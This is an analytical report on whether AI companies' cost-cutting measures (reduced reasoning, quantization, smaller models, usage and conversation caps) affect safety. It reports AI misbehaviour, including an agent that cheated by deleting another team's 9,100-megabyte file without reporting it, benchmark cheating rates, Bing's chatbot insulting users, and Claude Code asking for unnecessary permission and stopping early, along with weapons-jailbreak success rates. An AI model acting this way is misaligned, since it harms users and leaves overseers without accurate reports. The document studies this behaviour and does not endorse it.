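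Reasoning seems to help much less when the problem builds up over a conversation. The two reasoning models in Laban and colleagues' experiment, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, lost 36% and 39% of their scores over several turns, about as much as the other models. Reasoning models wrote answers 33% longer on average, and longer answers tended to contain more unfounded assumptions. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 showed 2.6 percentage points less delusional behaviour at high reasoning effort than at its default setting. The 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 5.5 points to an increase of 0.4, so high effort may have had no effect.

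What a model uses extra computing for may matter more than how much it uses. Aquilina and colleagues turned off the chatbots' built-in reasoning, but in some versions of their experiment the chatbot made a separate assessment of the user before each reply, which takes extra computing much as reasoning does. Assessing the user's distress improved safety in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was delusional. The chatbots had already detected distress about equally often in both cases, but failed to act on it when it came with a delusion. Assessing whether the user was delusional, together with a recommendation on how to respond, significantly reduced the confirmation of delusions. It did not fully restore the rate at which chatbots directed users to help, and the most vulnerable models were unreliable at detecting delusions.

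### Compressed models

Quantization makes a model cheaper to run by storing its parameters less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on one 80-gigabyte chip and leaves room for users' conversations. But 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so the system has to round every parameter to one of them, usually with a separate scale for each group of parameters.

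Engineers choose the rounding to keep the compressed model's calculations close to the original's on average. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) points out that this average does not measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests. It cites an experiment by Kharinaev and colleagues in which a compressed model lost its safety training but remained good at predicting text, a common measure of quality. A company that checked only quality could miss the damage, and *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) gives the same warning in its title.

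*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier experiments on how compression affects safety, which had conflicting results. Kumar and colleagues found that heavy compression made models more vulnerable to attack, but that moderate compression may have made them more resistant. Other researchers found that larger models behaved consistently under different compression methods, while the safety of smaller ones varied more. Safeguards tended to weaken more when engineers continued to train the model as part of the compression. Even harmless additional training can weaken safeguards, so lower precision may not be the only cause.

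*Q-resafe* (2025) compared how often models complied with harmful instructions before and after compression. It tested three kinds of data used during compression: ordinary useful examples, examples that encouraged obedience without being openly harmful, and harmful requests with harmful answers. It also proposed a way to repair models that had become less safe.

Repairs of this kind can be cheap. *Q-realign* (2026) used the compression step itself to restore safety that a model had lost through earlier training. This took less than 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. At least for models of that size, cost is a weak reason to release a compressed version without trying to repair it.

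Most of these experiments used open models and English requests, and many of the models were small. The experiments show that compression can weaken safeguards, but they provide little evidence about whether it has done so in ChatGPT or Claude, because outsiders rarely know the numerical precision at which a commercial provider stores its model's parameters.

### Large and small models from the same family

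A company can also offer a smaller model, which it may have trained to imitate a larger one (distillation). Comparing models within one company's family leaves fewer other differences than comparing models from different companies, though a company may still train its models differently.

Moore and colleagues tested several families on their real transcripts. The security company Gray Swan publishes results for current models on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures reward hacking, in which a model acting as an agent cheats on a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

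Lower percentages are better throughout the table.

| Test | Larger or more expensive model | Smaller or cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional behaviour (Moore and colleagues) | GPT-5.4: 15.6% | GPT-5.4-mini: 11.2%; GPT-5.4-nano: 18.0% |
| Delusional behaviour (Moore and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 64.1% | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 56.0% |
| Inappropriate relationship behaviour (Moore and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7: 27.0% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 13.6% |
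| Cheating on tasks (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Cheating on tasks (Gray Swan) | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% | Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6% |
| Successful attacks, chemical weapons (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 1.4% | GPT-6.2 Sol: 2.3% |
| Successful attacks, biological weapons (Gray Swan) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 2.9% | GPT-6.2 Sol: 3.3% |

On the transcripts, smaller models often did better. The two Claude models have different version numbers, so the comparison between them is weaker evidence than the others. A small model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, showed delusional behaviour in only about 13% of replies, but it discouraged harm in just 5% of the cases where it should have, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

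The more expensive model did better in every Gray Swan row. The weapons figures are for a single attempt, so the small differences between the two OpenAI models matter more when attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would succeed at least once about 25% of the time against Astra's chemical safeguards and 37% against Sol's. In practice, attempts are not independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure or keep repeating a method that can't work.

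The cheating rates are imprecise. According to Faisal, the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Given this uncertainty, Astra's 0.8% and Sol's 1.1% are effectively the same.

### Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash

The tracker's most striking contrast within one company is between two Google models. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while the cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Neon at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Flash's standard prices are $1.50 and $7.50, with an introductory discount of half until the end of 2026.

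Neon belongs to a newer generation, and Google may have changed the training data, methods and safety work between the two models, as well as the model's size. The comparison therefore does not establish that customers who pay less get a model that cheats more.

Gemini 4 Hydrogen helps separate the effect of price from that of generation, because it has the same standard price as Flash but belongs to the same generation as Neon. It cheated in 18.6% of runs. That differs from Flash's rate by 44.2 points, out of the 54.8-point gap between Neon and Flash. The other 10.6 points are the difference between Hydrogen and Neon, one of which costs half as much as the other.

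This division is only rough. Flash's introductory price made it cheaper than Hydrogen when Gray Swan published its results, and none of these prices shows what the models cost Google to run. Even within the new generation, price does not reliably predict cheating. Faisal reports cheating rates from 8.0% to 19.5% for the Gemini 4 models. The model at 19.5% was neither Neon nor Hydrogen, and every other Gemini 4 model on Google Cloud's list costs more than Hydrogen. At least one of the more expensive models therefore cheated about as often as the cheapest.

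Cheating also fell between versions of Anthropic's models, from 14.1% of runs with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. A provider that keeps an old model available because it is cheap to run may therefore expose users to more cheating, mainly due to the model's age.

The ranking also depends on which risk is tested. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

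A cleaner test of how price affects safety would run one model at two levels of reasoning or precision and keep everything else the same, as the experiments on reasoning effort and compression do. Companies could run such tests on their own commercial models, since they control both settings.

### From effects to motives

These experiments show that cutting costs can make a model more or less safe, depending on how it is done. Less reasoning often makes a model easier to attack, and compression sometimes weakens its safeguards, but shorter conversations can prevent some harmful replies. Limits on conversation length are therefore the main case in which it is hard to tell whether a company acted to save money or to protect users. A company that cuts reasoning or precision usually can't claim safety as its reason.

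None of the experiments can show why a company made its choice. In the earlier model of a conversation cap, experiments such as Moore and colleagues' help estimate the extra harm from one more turn, but not the weight the company gives to that harm or to the cost of computing.

The exception is when an extra turn adds no harm, because then a concern for safety can't explain the cap, however much the company cares. In Laban and colleagues' smaller experiment, splitting a task over eight turns reduced accuracy only slightly more than splitting it over two. Preventing that loss of accuracy would therefore be a poor reason to choose a cap of five turns over one of eight. This reasoning doesn't apply to a cap meant to prevent delusions, where extra messages do add harm.

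Even then, a company's motive depends on what it believed when it acted. Microsoft set its five-turn cap more than two years before Laban and colleagues published their results, and may have relied on its own tests or on user complaints. A company that lowers reasoning effort may not know that it has weakened its safeguards, or may have used the computing it saved to run more safety checks. To find out, an outsider would probably need the company's internal test results from the time.

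## Limits that companies openly attribute to computing capacity

Companies rarely publish the internal documents that would settle why they limited a service. But they have said that they imposed some limits to ration computing, and have given no safety reason for them. These limits are a useful baseline for the motive tests, which should point to cost in such cases.

### Claude's five-hour and weekly limits

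Anthropic sells individuals three paid Claude plans, called Pro, Max and Ultra. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, most paid plans have one usage limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly. Max subscribers get five times as much use as Pro subscribers in each period. The Max and Ultra plans also have a separate weekly limit for the expensive Fable models. Anthropic said in a 2025 help page, *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, that it might add weekly or monthly caps "to manage capacity and ensure fair access to all users".

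Anthropic tells its customers that how much of their allowance a message uses depends on the model, the features, and the length and complexity of the conversation. A message late in a long conversation therefore uses more of the allowance than the same message in a new one. This weakens the financial case for also capping the length of conversations, because subscribers who have long conversations already use up their allowance sooner.

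Subscribers who reach a limit can buy more usage at pay-as-you-go prices. Anthropic exempts Ultra subscribers with verified accounts from the five-hour limit. Verification doesn't make tokens cheaper to produce, so Anthropic may also want to stop several people from sharing one account, which would increase the account's use.

### Tighter limits at peak hours

In March 2026 Anthropic tried to move its customers' work out of the busiest hours, which it defined as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays (morning across the United States and afternoon in Europe). It first doubled the five-hour usage allowance outside those hours for customers on the free, Pro, Max and Team plans, from 13 to 28 March (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026).

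On 26 March, before the promotion ended, an Anthropic employee announced on X that free, Pro and Max users would now use up their five-hour allowance faster during the same busy hours. According to the announcement, which PiunikaWeb (2026) reported, about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Pro subscribers would be affected most, while only about 2% of subscribers to the larger Max 20x plan would notice a difference.

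The weekly limits stayed the same, so a subscriber who moved work to the evening could do as much as before. Anthropic was changing when people used its chips more than how much they used them, as peak-load pricing does through prices. The announcement advised customers to run large background jobs outside the busy hours, according to TokenKarma's guide for heavy users, *Peak Hours and Usage Limits*. TokenKarma adds that Anthropic never listed the busy hours on a support page.

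On 6 May, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on the Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans, and stopped reducing the limits at peak hours for Pro and Max users. Wombatech's *Claude Code Usage Limits (2026)* (2026) attributes the change to an agreement with SpaceX for the use of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. This is close to an ideal test of whether computing capacity was the motive for the limits, because Anthropic loosened them as soon as its capacity grew and did not release a new model that day.

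### ChatGPT Work and Codex

OpenAI also removed the five-hour limits on ChatGPT Work, which carries out long tasks for the user, and on Codex, its coding tool, after it released GPT-5.6. On 25 August 2026 it restored them for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, but not for subscribers to the two Pro plans, which cost $100 and $200 a month. Both groups still had weekly limits. *Bad news* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of Codex and ChatGPT, gave two reasons for the change. He said the limits would help OpenAI manage its computing capacity while keeping the weekly allowance generous. He said they would also help Plus subscribers, many of them new or casual users who often used up their weekly allowance by accident and were then confused.

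A five-hour limit spreads out demand, which helps a company that is short of chips at busy times, and it doesn't have to reduce what a customer gets in a week. If the weekly allowance were eight times the five-hour limit, a Plus subscriber would need at least 35 hours to use it all, whereas a Pro subscriber with the same allowance could use it in one afternoon.

The limit also helps the confused user somewhat, but OpenAI could have done that with a warning or an optional limit. A compulsory limit for everyone on Plus fits the computing reason better. Pro subscribers were exempt, but Sottiaux said they might get five-hour limits in a couple of months.

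In November, OpenAI was preparing to merge the separate allowances for ChatGPT and Codex into one for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. According to TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, harder tasks would use more of the shared allowance, while ordinary conversations in ChatGPT's Instant mode would not count towards it. OpenAI said most subscribers shouldn't have to wait for their allowance to reset more often than before.

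Exempting Instant conversations makes sense if the limit is meant to save computing, because a quick reply uses little of it compared with a long task. A programmer might use up the allowance in a morning. The exemption would make much less sense if the limit were a safety measure, because people can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or discuss their delusions with it, in ordinary conversation. A subscriber could talk to ChatGPT this way all night without using any of the allowance.

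### How the limits fare on the motive tests

Since the companies have stated their reason, these limits can serve as a check on the tests themselves.

| Test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Serving becomes cheaper or capacity grows | Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits |
| Chips are busy | Anthropic tightened limits on weekday mornings, US time |
| Customer offers to pay more | Anthropic sells credits and larger plans; OpenAI exempted Pro subscribers |
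| What sets off the limit | Amount of computing, whatever the subject |
| Customer pays by the token | No five-hour allowance, but Anthropic restricted how fast developers could use Opus |

All five results fit a cost motive. The last one fits because the theory predicts that companies will limit customers who pay by usage only when chips are scarce, and Anthropic raised its limits for developers and subscribers on the same day in May.

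The results are less useful for distinguishing cost from a wish to sell upgrades, since either motive would lead a company to measure computing use and exempt people who pay more. Only the first two rows clearly favour cost as the explanation, and both concern Anthropic. OpenAI's limits may also reflect a shortage, as Sottiaux said, but the company would have had reason to exempt its more expensive plans even if it had enough chips.

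### The complaints about Claude Code

In the same months as the peak-hour limits, Anthropic faced a dispute about the quality of its service. Many Claude Code users suspected the company of saving computing by giving them worse answers, which are harder to notice than usage limits.

Developers complained that Claude Code was ignoring instructions, taking poor shortcuts and making more mistakes on long tasks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. The most widely shared complaint was an analysis on GitHub, apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before making changes to editing with much less preparation. It also gave up early and asked for unnecessary permission. Laurenzo linked these habits to a fall in reasoning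 and called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the analysis was probably based partly on a misreading of the data. Cherny said that Anthropic had stopped showing users the full reasoning, but the model was still doing it. Cherny confirmed that Opus 4.6 had been setting its own amount of reasoning for each task since early February, and that Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium in early March because users had said that Claude was using too many tokens.

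The lower default cannot explain every complaint. The decline in Laurenzo's data began in February, before Anthropic lowered the default. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had set the effort to maximum and still found Claude Code "extremely sloppy".

### Three engineering faults

On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the problems to three changes in the software around the models.

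| Change | In effect (2026) | Stated purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and fewer tokens | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's inactivity | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to a session | A bug deleted reasoning at every later turn |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Shorter replies | Scores fell 3% on one test |

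Anthropic called the first change "the wrong tradeoff". At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic added notices to remind them, but most kept the default, so it determined the quality of service they received.

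The second change was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after at least an hour. A bug made the software keep deleting all but the latest reasoning at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made its earlier edits. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing text it had already processed. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their limits unexpectedly fast.

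This bug probably increased Anthropic's computing use. At Fable 5's launch prices, reading stored text cost a tenth as much as processing it afresh. If computing use followed the same ratio and the system had to reprocess all the remaining text, the deletions would have saved computing only if they removed more than 90% of the history. A company that wanted to ration its chips would have had little reason to keep such a bug.

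The third change was an instruction for Claude to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal testing, and it found the 3% drop only when it ran a wider set of tests during the investigation.

The bug and the tighter peak-hour limits both began on 26 March, and both could make subscribers reach their usage limits early. Users could have told them apart by timing. The peak-hour limits applied only on weekday mornings in the United States, while the bug could occur at any hour, but only in sessions that had been idle. Neither fully explains the complaints, because PiunikaWeb reported that users had already been complaining about their limits for days.

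Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers on 23 April. It promised broader tests and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less intelligent, and said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

### What Anthropic admitted and what users suspected

Anthropic has admitted that Claude Code got worse because of three problems. It said it caused one deliberately, by lowering the default effort, and the other two by mistake. It has also admitted being short of computing capacity. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a company statement that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours.

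Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced Claude's reasoning to save computing capacity. Anthropic denies this. A spokesperson said the company does not degrade its models to serve demand better, and Anthropic wrote in the April post, "We never intentionally degrade our models." OpenAI's revenue chief claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity, but OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in making that claim, and the memo does not show why Anthropic changed the default.

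Anthropic's denial can be true even though the company knowingly gave most users slightly less intelligent answers, because it lowered the default effort without altering the models. The developer Willison (2026) accepted that the models were not to blame but said the complaints had been "grounded in real problems". His account draws on Anthropic's post, so it is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic's stated reasons for the lower default are also hard to separate from the shortage. One was that subscribers would get more out of their usage limits. Those limits exist because computing is scarce, so when subscribers use fewer tokens, Anthropic saves capacity too. Faster replies are a separate benefit, and the program's apparent freezing was a real fault. But Anthropic had reason to lower the default both to improve the service and to save computing capacity, and it has not published anything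 showing which mattered more.

Developers who connected directly to Anthropic's models and paid by the token had none of these problems, but this doesn't show whether the changes were meant to save computing. A company trying to save computing would spare these customers, because it earns more when they use more. However, they would also have escaped honest mistakes, because all three changes were in software they weren't using.

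Outside measurements of the damage vary. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, head of the security company TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and unfinished tasks. Kennedy warned that inexperienced developers might not notice such flaws. The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Veracode compared models, so its result does not rule out a decline in the software around them. If Kennedy's figure is roughly right, changes that Anthropic made for speed and economy also made its customers' programs less secure.

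Some of Anthropic's other decisions that April were more openly about money. It showed about 2% of new customers a price list in which the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. Its head of growth called this a test and said the way people used the plans had "changed fundamentally". Anthropic had reportedly moved business customers towards paying for what they used. Users also suspected that Anthropic had restricted the release of Mythos because it was short of chips, though the company gave security as the reason.

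### Revenue and computing costs in the S-1

Anthropic's finances became public on 26 October, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document US companies must file before they first sell shares to the public.

According to Kahn, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, and producing tokens for customers cost $2.4 billion. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, so Anthropic made money on serving customers on average, though it may have lost a lot on its heaviest subscribers. About 80% of the revenue came from business customers who paid according to use. When Anthropic is short of computing capacity, it therefore has a reason to limit subscribers first, because it can use the freed chips to serve customers who pay for every token.

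Most of Anthropic's computing goes to research and development rather than serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put the total computing bill for the half-year at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers. Kahn gives a higher figure for research, $9.7 billion including infrastructure. Depending on the figures used, serving customers took between about 20% and 27% of the total.

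Anthropic's shortage of computing for customers therefore results partly from how it divides its chips between research and customers. When it tightened the peak-hour limits in March, it could presumably have delayed some research instead. Such a delay might have been a poor decision, because Anthropic needs research to produce its next model, and not every research chip can easily be switched to serving customers for six hours a day. But tightening the limits was still a choice, much like Microsoft's decision to put its own products ahead of its cloud customers.

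A company without enough computing can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Anthropic limited usage in March and then increasingly bought capacity. Between May and October it signed agreements with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

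Buying computing capacity at short notice was expensive for Anthropic. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the third-quarter results from an amended filing on 2 November. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

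If a tighter usage limit let Anthropic rent fewer chips on short-term contracts, the company saved the short-term price of each chip it didn't rent, which was higher than the average price of its computing.

### Commitments of $800 billion or more

Anthropic has also committed to buying hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Published totals differ because they cover different contracts and dates. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, Kahn counted up to $750 billion including chip leases, and Downing and Mowshowitz each gave about $800 billion. In the amended filing, all purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

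About $213.8 billion of that is in agreements that Anthropic can still end or that depend on conditions, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note for investors. The remaining roughly $680 billion is firm. Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. If its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, it would bring in $67.8 billion over four quarters, slightly less than those payments alone, so Anthropic is relying on further growth.

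These commitments could lead Anthropic to tighten or loosen its usage limits. Until the new data centres open, it has to ration its existing computing capacity or pay extra for more. Once they open, it will owe the money whether or not anyone uses the chips, and it will want subscribers to use Claude enough to keep paying. If limited capacity is the reason for Anthropic's usage limits, they should loosen as the new chips arrive, unless demand or research takes up the added capacity.

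### The cost of safety in the filing

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to the filing, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty allows Anthropic to give up some profit for safety but does not specify how much.

Kahn's figures separate the cost of serving customers from research, but not the cost of safety checks from the cost of replies. The overheads that Anthropic's researchers measured for its classifiers allow a rough estimate. If checks on all traffic added 1% to the cost of replies, they would account for about $24 million of the $2.4 billion. At the 23.7% overhead of the first classifiers, the amount would be about $460 million.

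Anthropic warned investors that an AI catastrophe could cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover, and that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned (whether they behave as intended) "may decline". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) also describes how the company has already lost business over a restriction on its models. Anthropic refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, because that would include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warns in the filing that other customers may delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute.

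The income test is inconclusive for this refusal because the net effect on Anthropic's income is unknown. Anthropic gave up government revenue by refusing, which suggests it kept the restriction for reasons other than money. But in the April article on the complaints, Nolan reported that a wave of public support over the dispute had led many people to switch to Claude from rivals such as ChatGPT.

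Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic used the filing to play down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company addressing investors has a reason to do that whatever it intends, so the wording is weak evidence of how it will act. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that a more practical test is whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep it after a missed revenue target. A pause would not stop the payments Anthropic owes over the coming year, which average about $190 million a day.

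## Caps on the length of conversations

Companies usually say they limit the number of turns or hours in a conversation because models can go wrong in long chats or because users can become dependent on them. Long conversations also cost more to serve, so these caps can save money too. Claude's five-hour and weekly allowances limit computing use instead, and Anthropic presents them as a way to manage capacity.

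### Bing in February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. Some of them soon had disturbing conversations with it. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) reports that the chatbot insulted the looks of Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In a conversation with Kevin Roose of the New York Times, it called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and told him he didn't love his spouse. When another tester tried to persuade it that the year was 2023, it replied, "You have not been a good user," according to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* (2023).

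Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Some testers had chatted for two hours at a stretch. Microsoft thought that very long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. The company was considering a tool to let users clear the conversation and start again.

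On 17 February Microsoft went further and limited everyone to five turns per session and 50 per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the earlier text. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft repeated that very long sessions could confuse the model. It also said that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. In *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*, Comeau (2023) reported slightly different figures from a spokesperson, who said that 90% of sessions had fewer than 15 messages and under 1% had 55 or more.

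The session cap fits Microsoft's reason well, because if old text confuses the model, clearing it removes the cause. The timing also points to safety. The cap came within days of the bad publicity, and nothing suggests that Microsoft's chip supply changed that week. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told CBS News in *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that engineers had fixed the problem within 24 hours, partly by limiting the number of questions and the length of conversations.

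The cap of five questions is harder to explain. Microsoft had reported trouble at 15 questions, so a cap of ten would have left some margin. Microsoft might have chosen five as a precaution while it investigated, but a shortage of chips would also have been a reason to choose the lower cap.

The stated reason, that long conversations confuse the model, explains the daily cap less well. Fifty one-turn sessions would use up the day's allowance without ever giving the model a long conversation. Ordinary searches also counted towards the total at first, as Microsoft disclosed when it promised to stop counting them, even though a search involves no long conversation.

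A daily cap could serve safety by slowing down people who keep restarting conversations to provoke the chatbot and by limiting how long anyone spends with it, but Microsoft didn't offer either reason. Two months later, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of its safety measures, listed the limit on turns per session as a remedy for "conversational drift" but did not mention the daily limit.

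### What the Bing caps could have saved

Bing was expensive to run compared with ordinary search. The Japan Times (2023) reported that John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said an exchange with a large language model cost about ten times as much as a standard keyword search. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that ChatGPT cost a couple of cents or more per conversation. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that each ChatGPT query cost 0.36 cents.

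At 0.36 cents per reply, a tester who used all 50 turns would have cost Microsoft 18 cents a day, and all of the roughly one million testers together would have cost $180,000 a day. Bing's model was more powerful than ChatGPT's and probably cost more per reply, but very few testers can have come near the limit, so the daily cap would have saved little on ordinary people. It would have saved much more on automated programs, since one that sent 10,000 queries a day would have cost $36 without the cap.

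The session cap could have saved more, because the model processes all the earlier turns again at each new turn. Microsoft's usage figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that out of every 100 conversations, 90 had three turns, nine had ten and one had 25. Suppose also that messages are 100 tokens and replies 400, as in the fifty-turn example, that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and that there is no caching. The cap would then reduce the total cost by about 18% if users split their longer conversations into five-turn sessions, or by about 34% if they gave up after the fifth turn.

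Bing probably saved less than this by splitting conversations. According to Microsoft's account of its safety measures, Bing gave the model only the recent part of the conversation, along with standing instructions and search results. Earlier text therefore stopped adding to the cost at some point, and the instructions and search results cost as much in a short session as in a long one. Still, even a 10% saving would have been worthwhile for a company that couldn't get enough chips.

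It is less clear what Microsoft gave up by capping conversations. It was trying to win users from Google, and testers complained about the short sessions. Lesley Stahl, the CBS interviewer, told Smith that Bing had been "loads of fun" before the limits and no longer was. But Microsoft had described Bing chiefly as a search tool, and an hour-long conversation about the chatbot's feelings would have brought in little advertising revenue.

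### From five turns to thirty

Microsoft started to relax the caps after four days. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, it attributed the caps to "a handful of cases" and promised to bring back longer chats responsibly. The table gives the later increases, with dates from Microsoft's staff, Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* and Huculak's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

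| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | Not reported | 100 |
| Early March | 8, then 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft was short of chips for most of this period. In mid-March, The Information's *Microsoft Rations Access to AI Hardware for Internal Teams* reported that the company was limiting some of its own teams' access to AI hardware to keep enough capacity for Bing's chatbot and its forthcoming Office tools. Microsoft raised Bing's limits at least three times that month. On 8 May, after Microsoft had opened Bing to everyone, Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, apologised for slow replies. "We are not adding GPUs fast enough," he wrote, according to Neowin (2023). Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and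 30 in-session turns* (2023) reported that Microsoft raised the caps by half less than four weeks later.

Microsoft loosened the caps during a chip shortage, which is weak evidence that their main purpose wasn't to ration chips. Microsoft was protecting Bing at the expense of other teams, so Bing's own supply may have been growing. The later increases also took little extra computing power, because hardly anyone needed them. Parakhin wrote that September, in a post quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2023), "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously".

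Replies were getting cheaper too. OnMSFT (2023) reported that when Microsoft announced the rise to 15 turns, it was also testing a change that made replies shorter and quicker in Balanced, one of Bing's three chat modes. *Cost Containment for Generative AI* later reported that Bing Chat was already using smaller models that Microsoft had trained to imitate OpenAI's larger ones. Microsoft said it was improving the model's behaviour during the same months. Cost and risk per turn were therefore probably both falling, and the price test can't separate them when both fall.

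The session cap was 15 turns by mid-March, the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, and 30 by June. Either Microsoft had largely fixed the model or it had decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The cap's purpose had also changed. Parakhin called the 30-turn limit "more of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start a new conversation when the topic changed. He added that Microsoft could have detected topic changes automatically, but that would have taken an extra call to the model and slowed Bing down. Microsoft therefore kept the cap partly because a fixed limit was cheaper and faster than checking each conversation for a change of topic.

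### Who escaped the caps

In May 2023 Microsoft let people use Bing Chat without signing in but limited them to five turns per session, as Okemwa reported in *Microsoft bumps Bing Chat's character limit to 4,000*. Signed-in users had 20. Microsoft had originally capped conversations because long ones confused the model, but that can't explain the difference, since a long chat confuses the model equally whether or not the user is signed in. Microsoft had another safety reason, since it said that accounts discouraged abuse and let it act against people who broke its rules. It also had a commercial reason to want people to sign in.

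The same article reported that Microsoft had doubled the maximum length of a message from 2,000 characters to 4,000, so a user could enter twice as much text in a five-turn session. If Microsoft had been using the caps to control computing use closely, it would have needed to track the length of messages as well as their number.

In January 2024 Microsoft dropped the daily limit for free users of the consumer chatbot, by then called Copilot, although it still watched for automated copying of its answers (MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024)). On 2 April Microsoft removed the caps on chat length and daily chats for business customers with a paid Copilot for Microsoft 365 licence, but Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* still listed limits of 30 turns per chat and 300 chats per day for employees without one.

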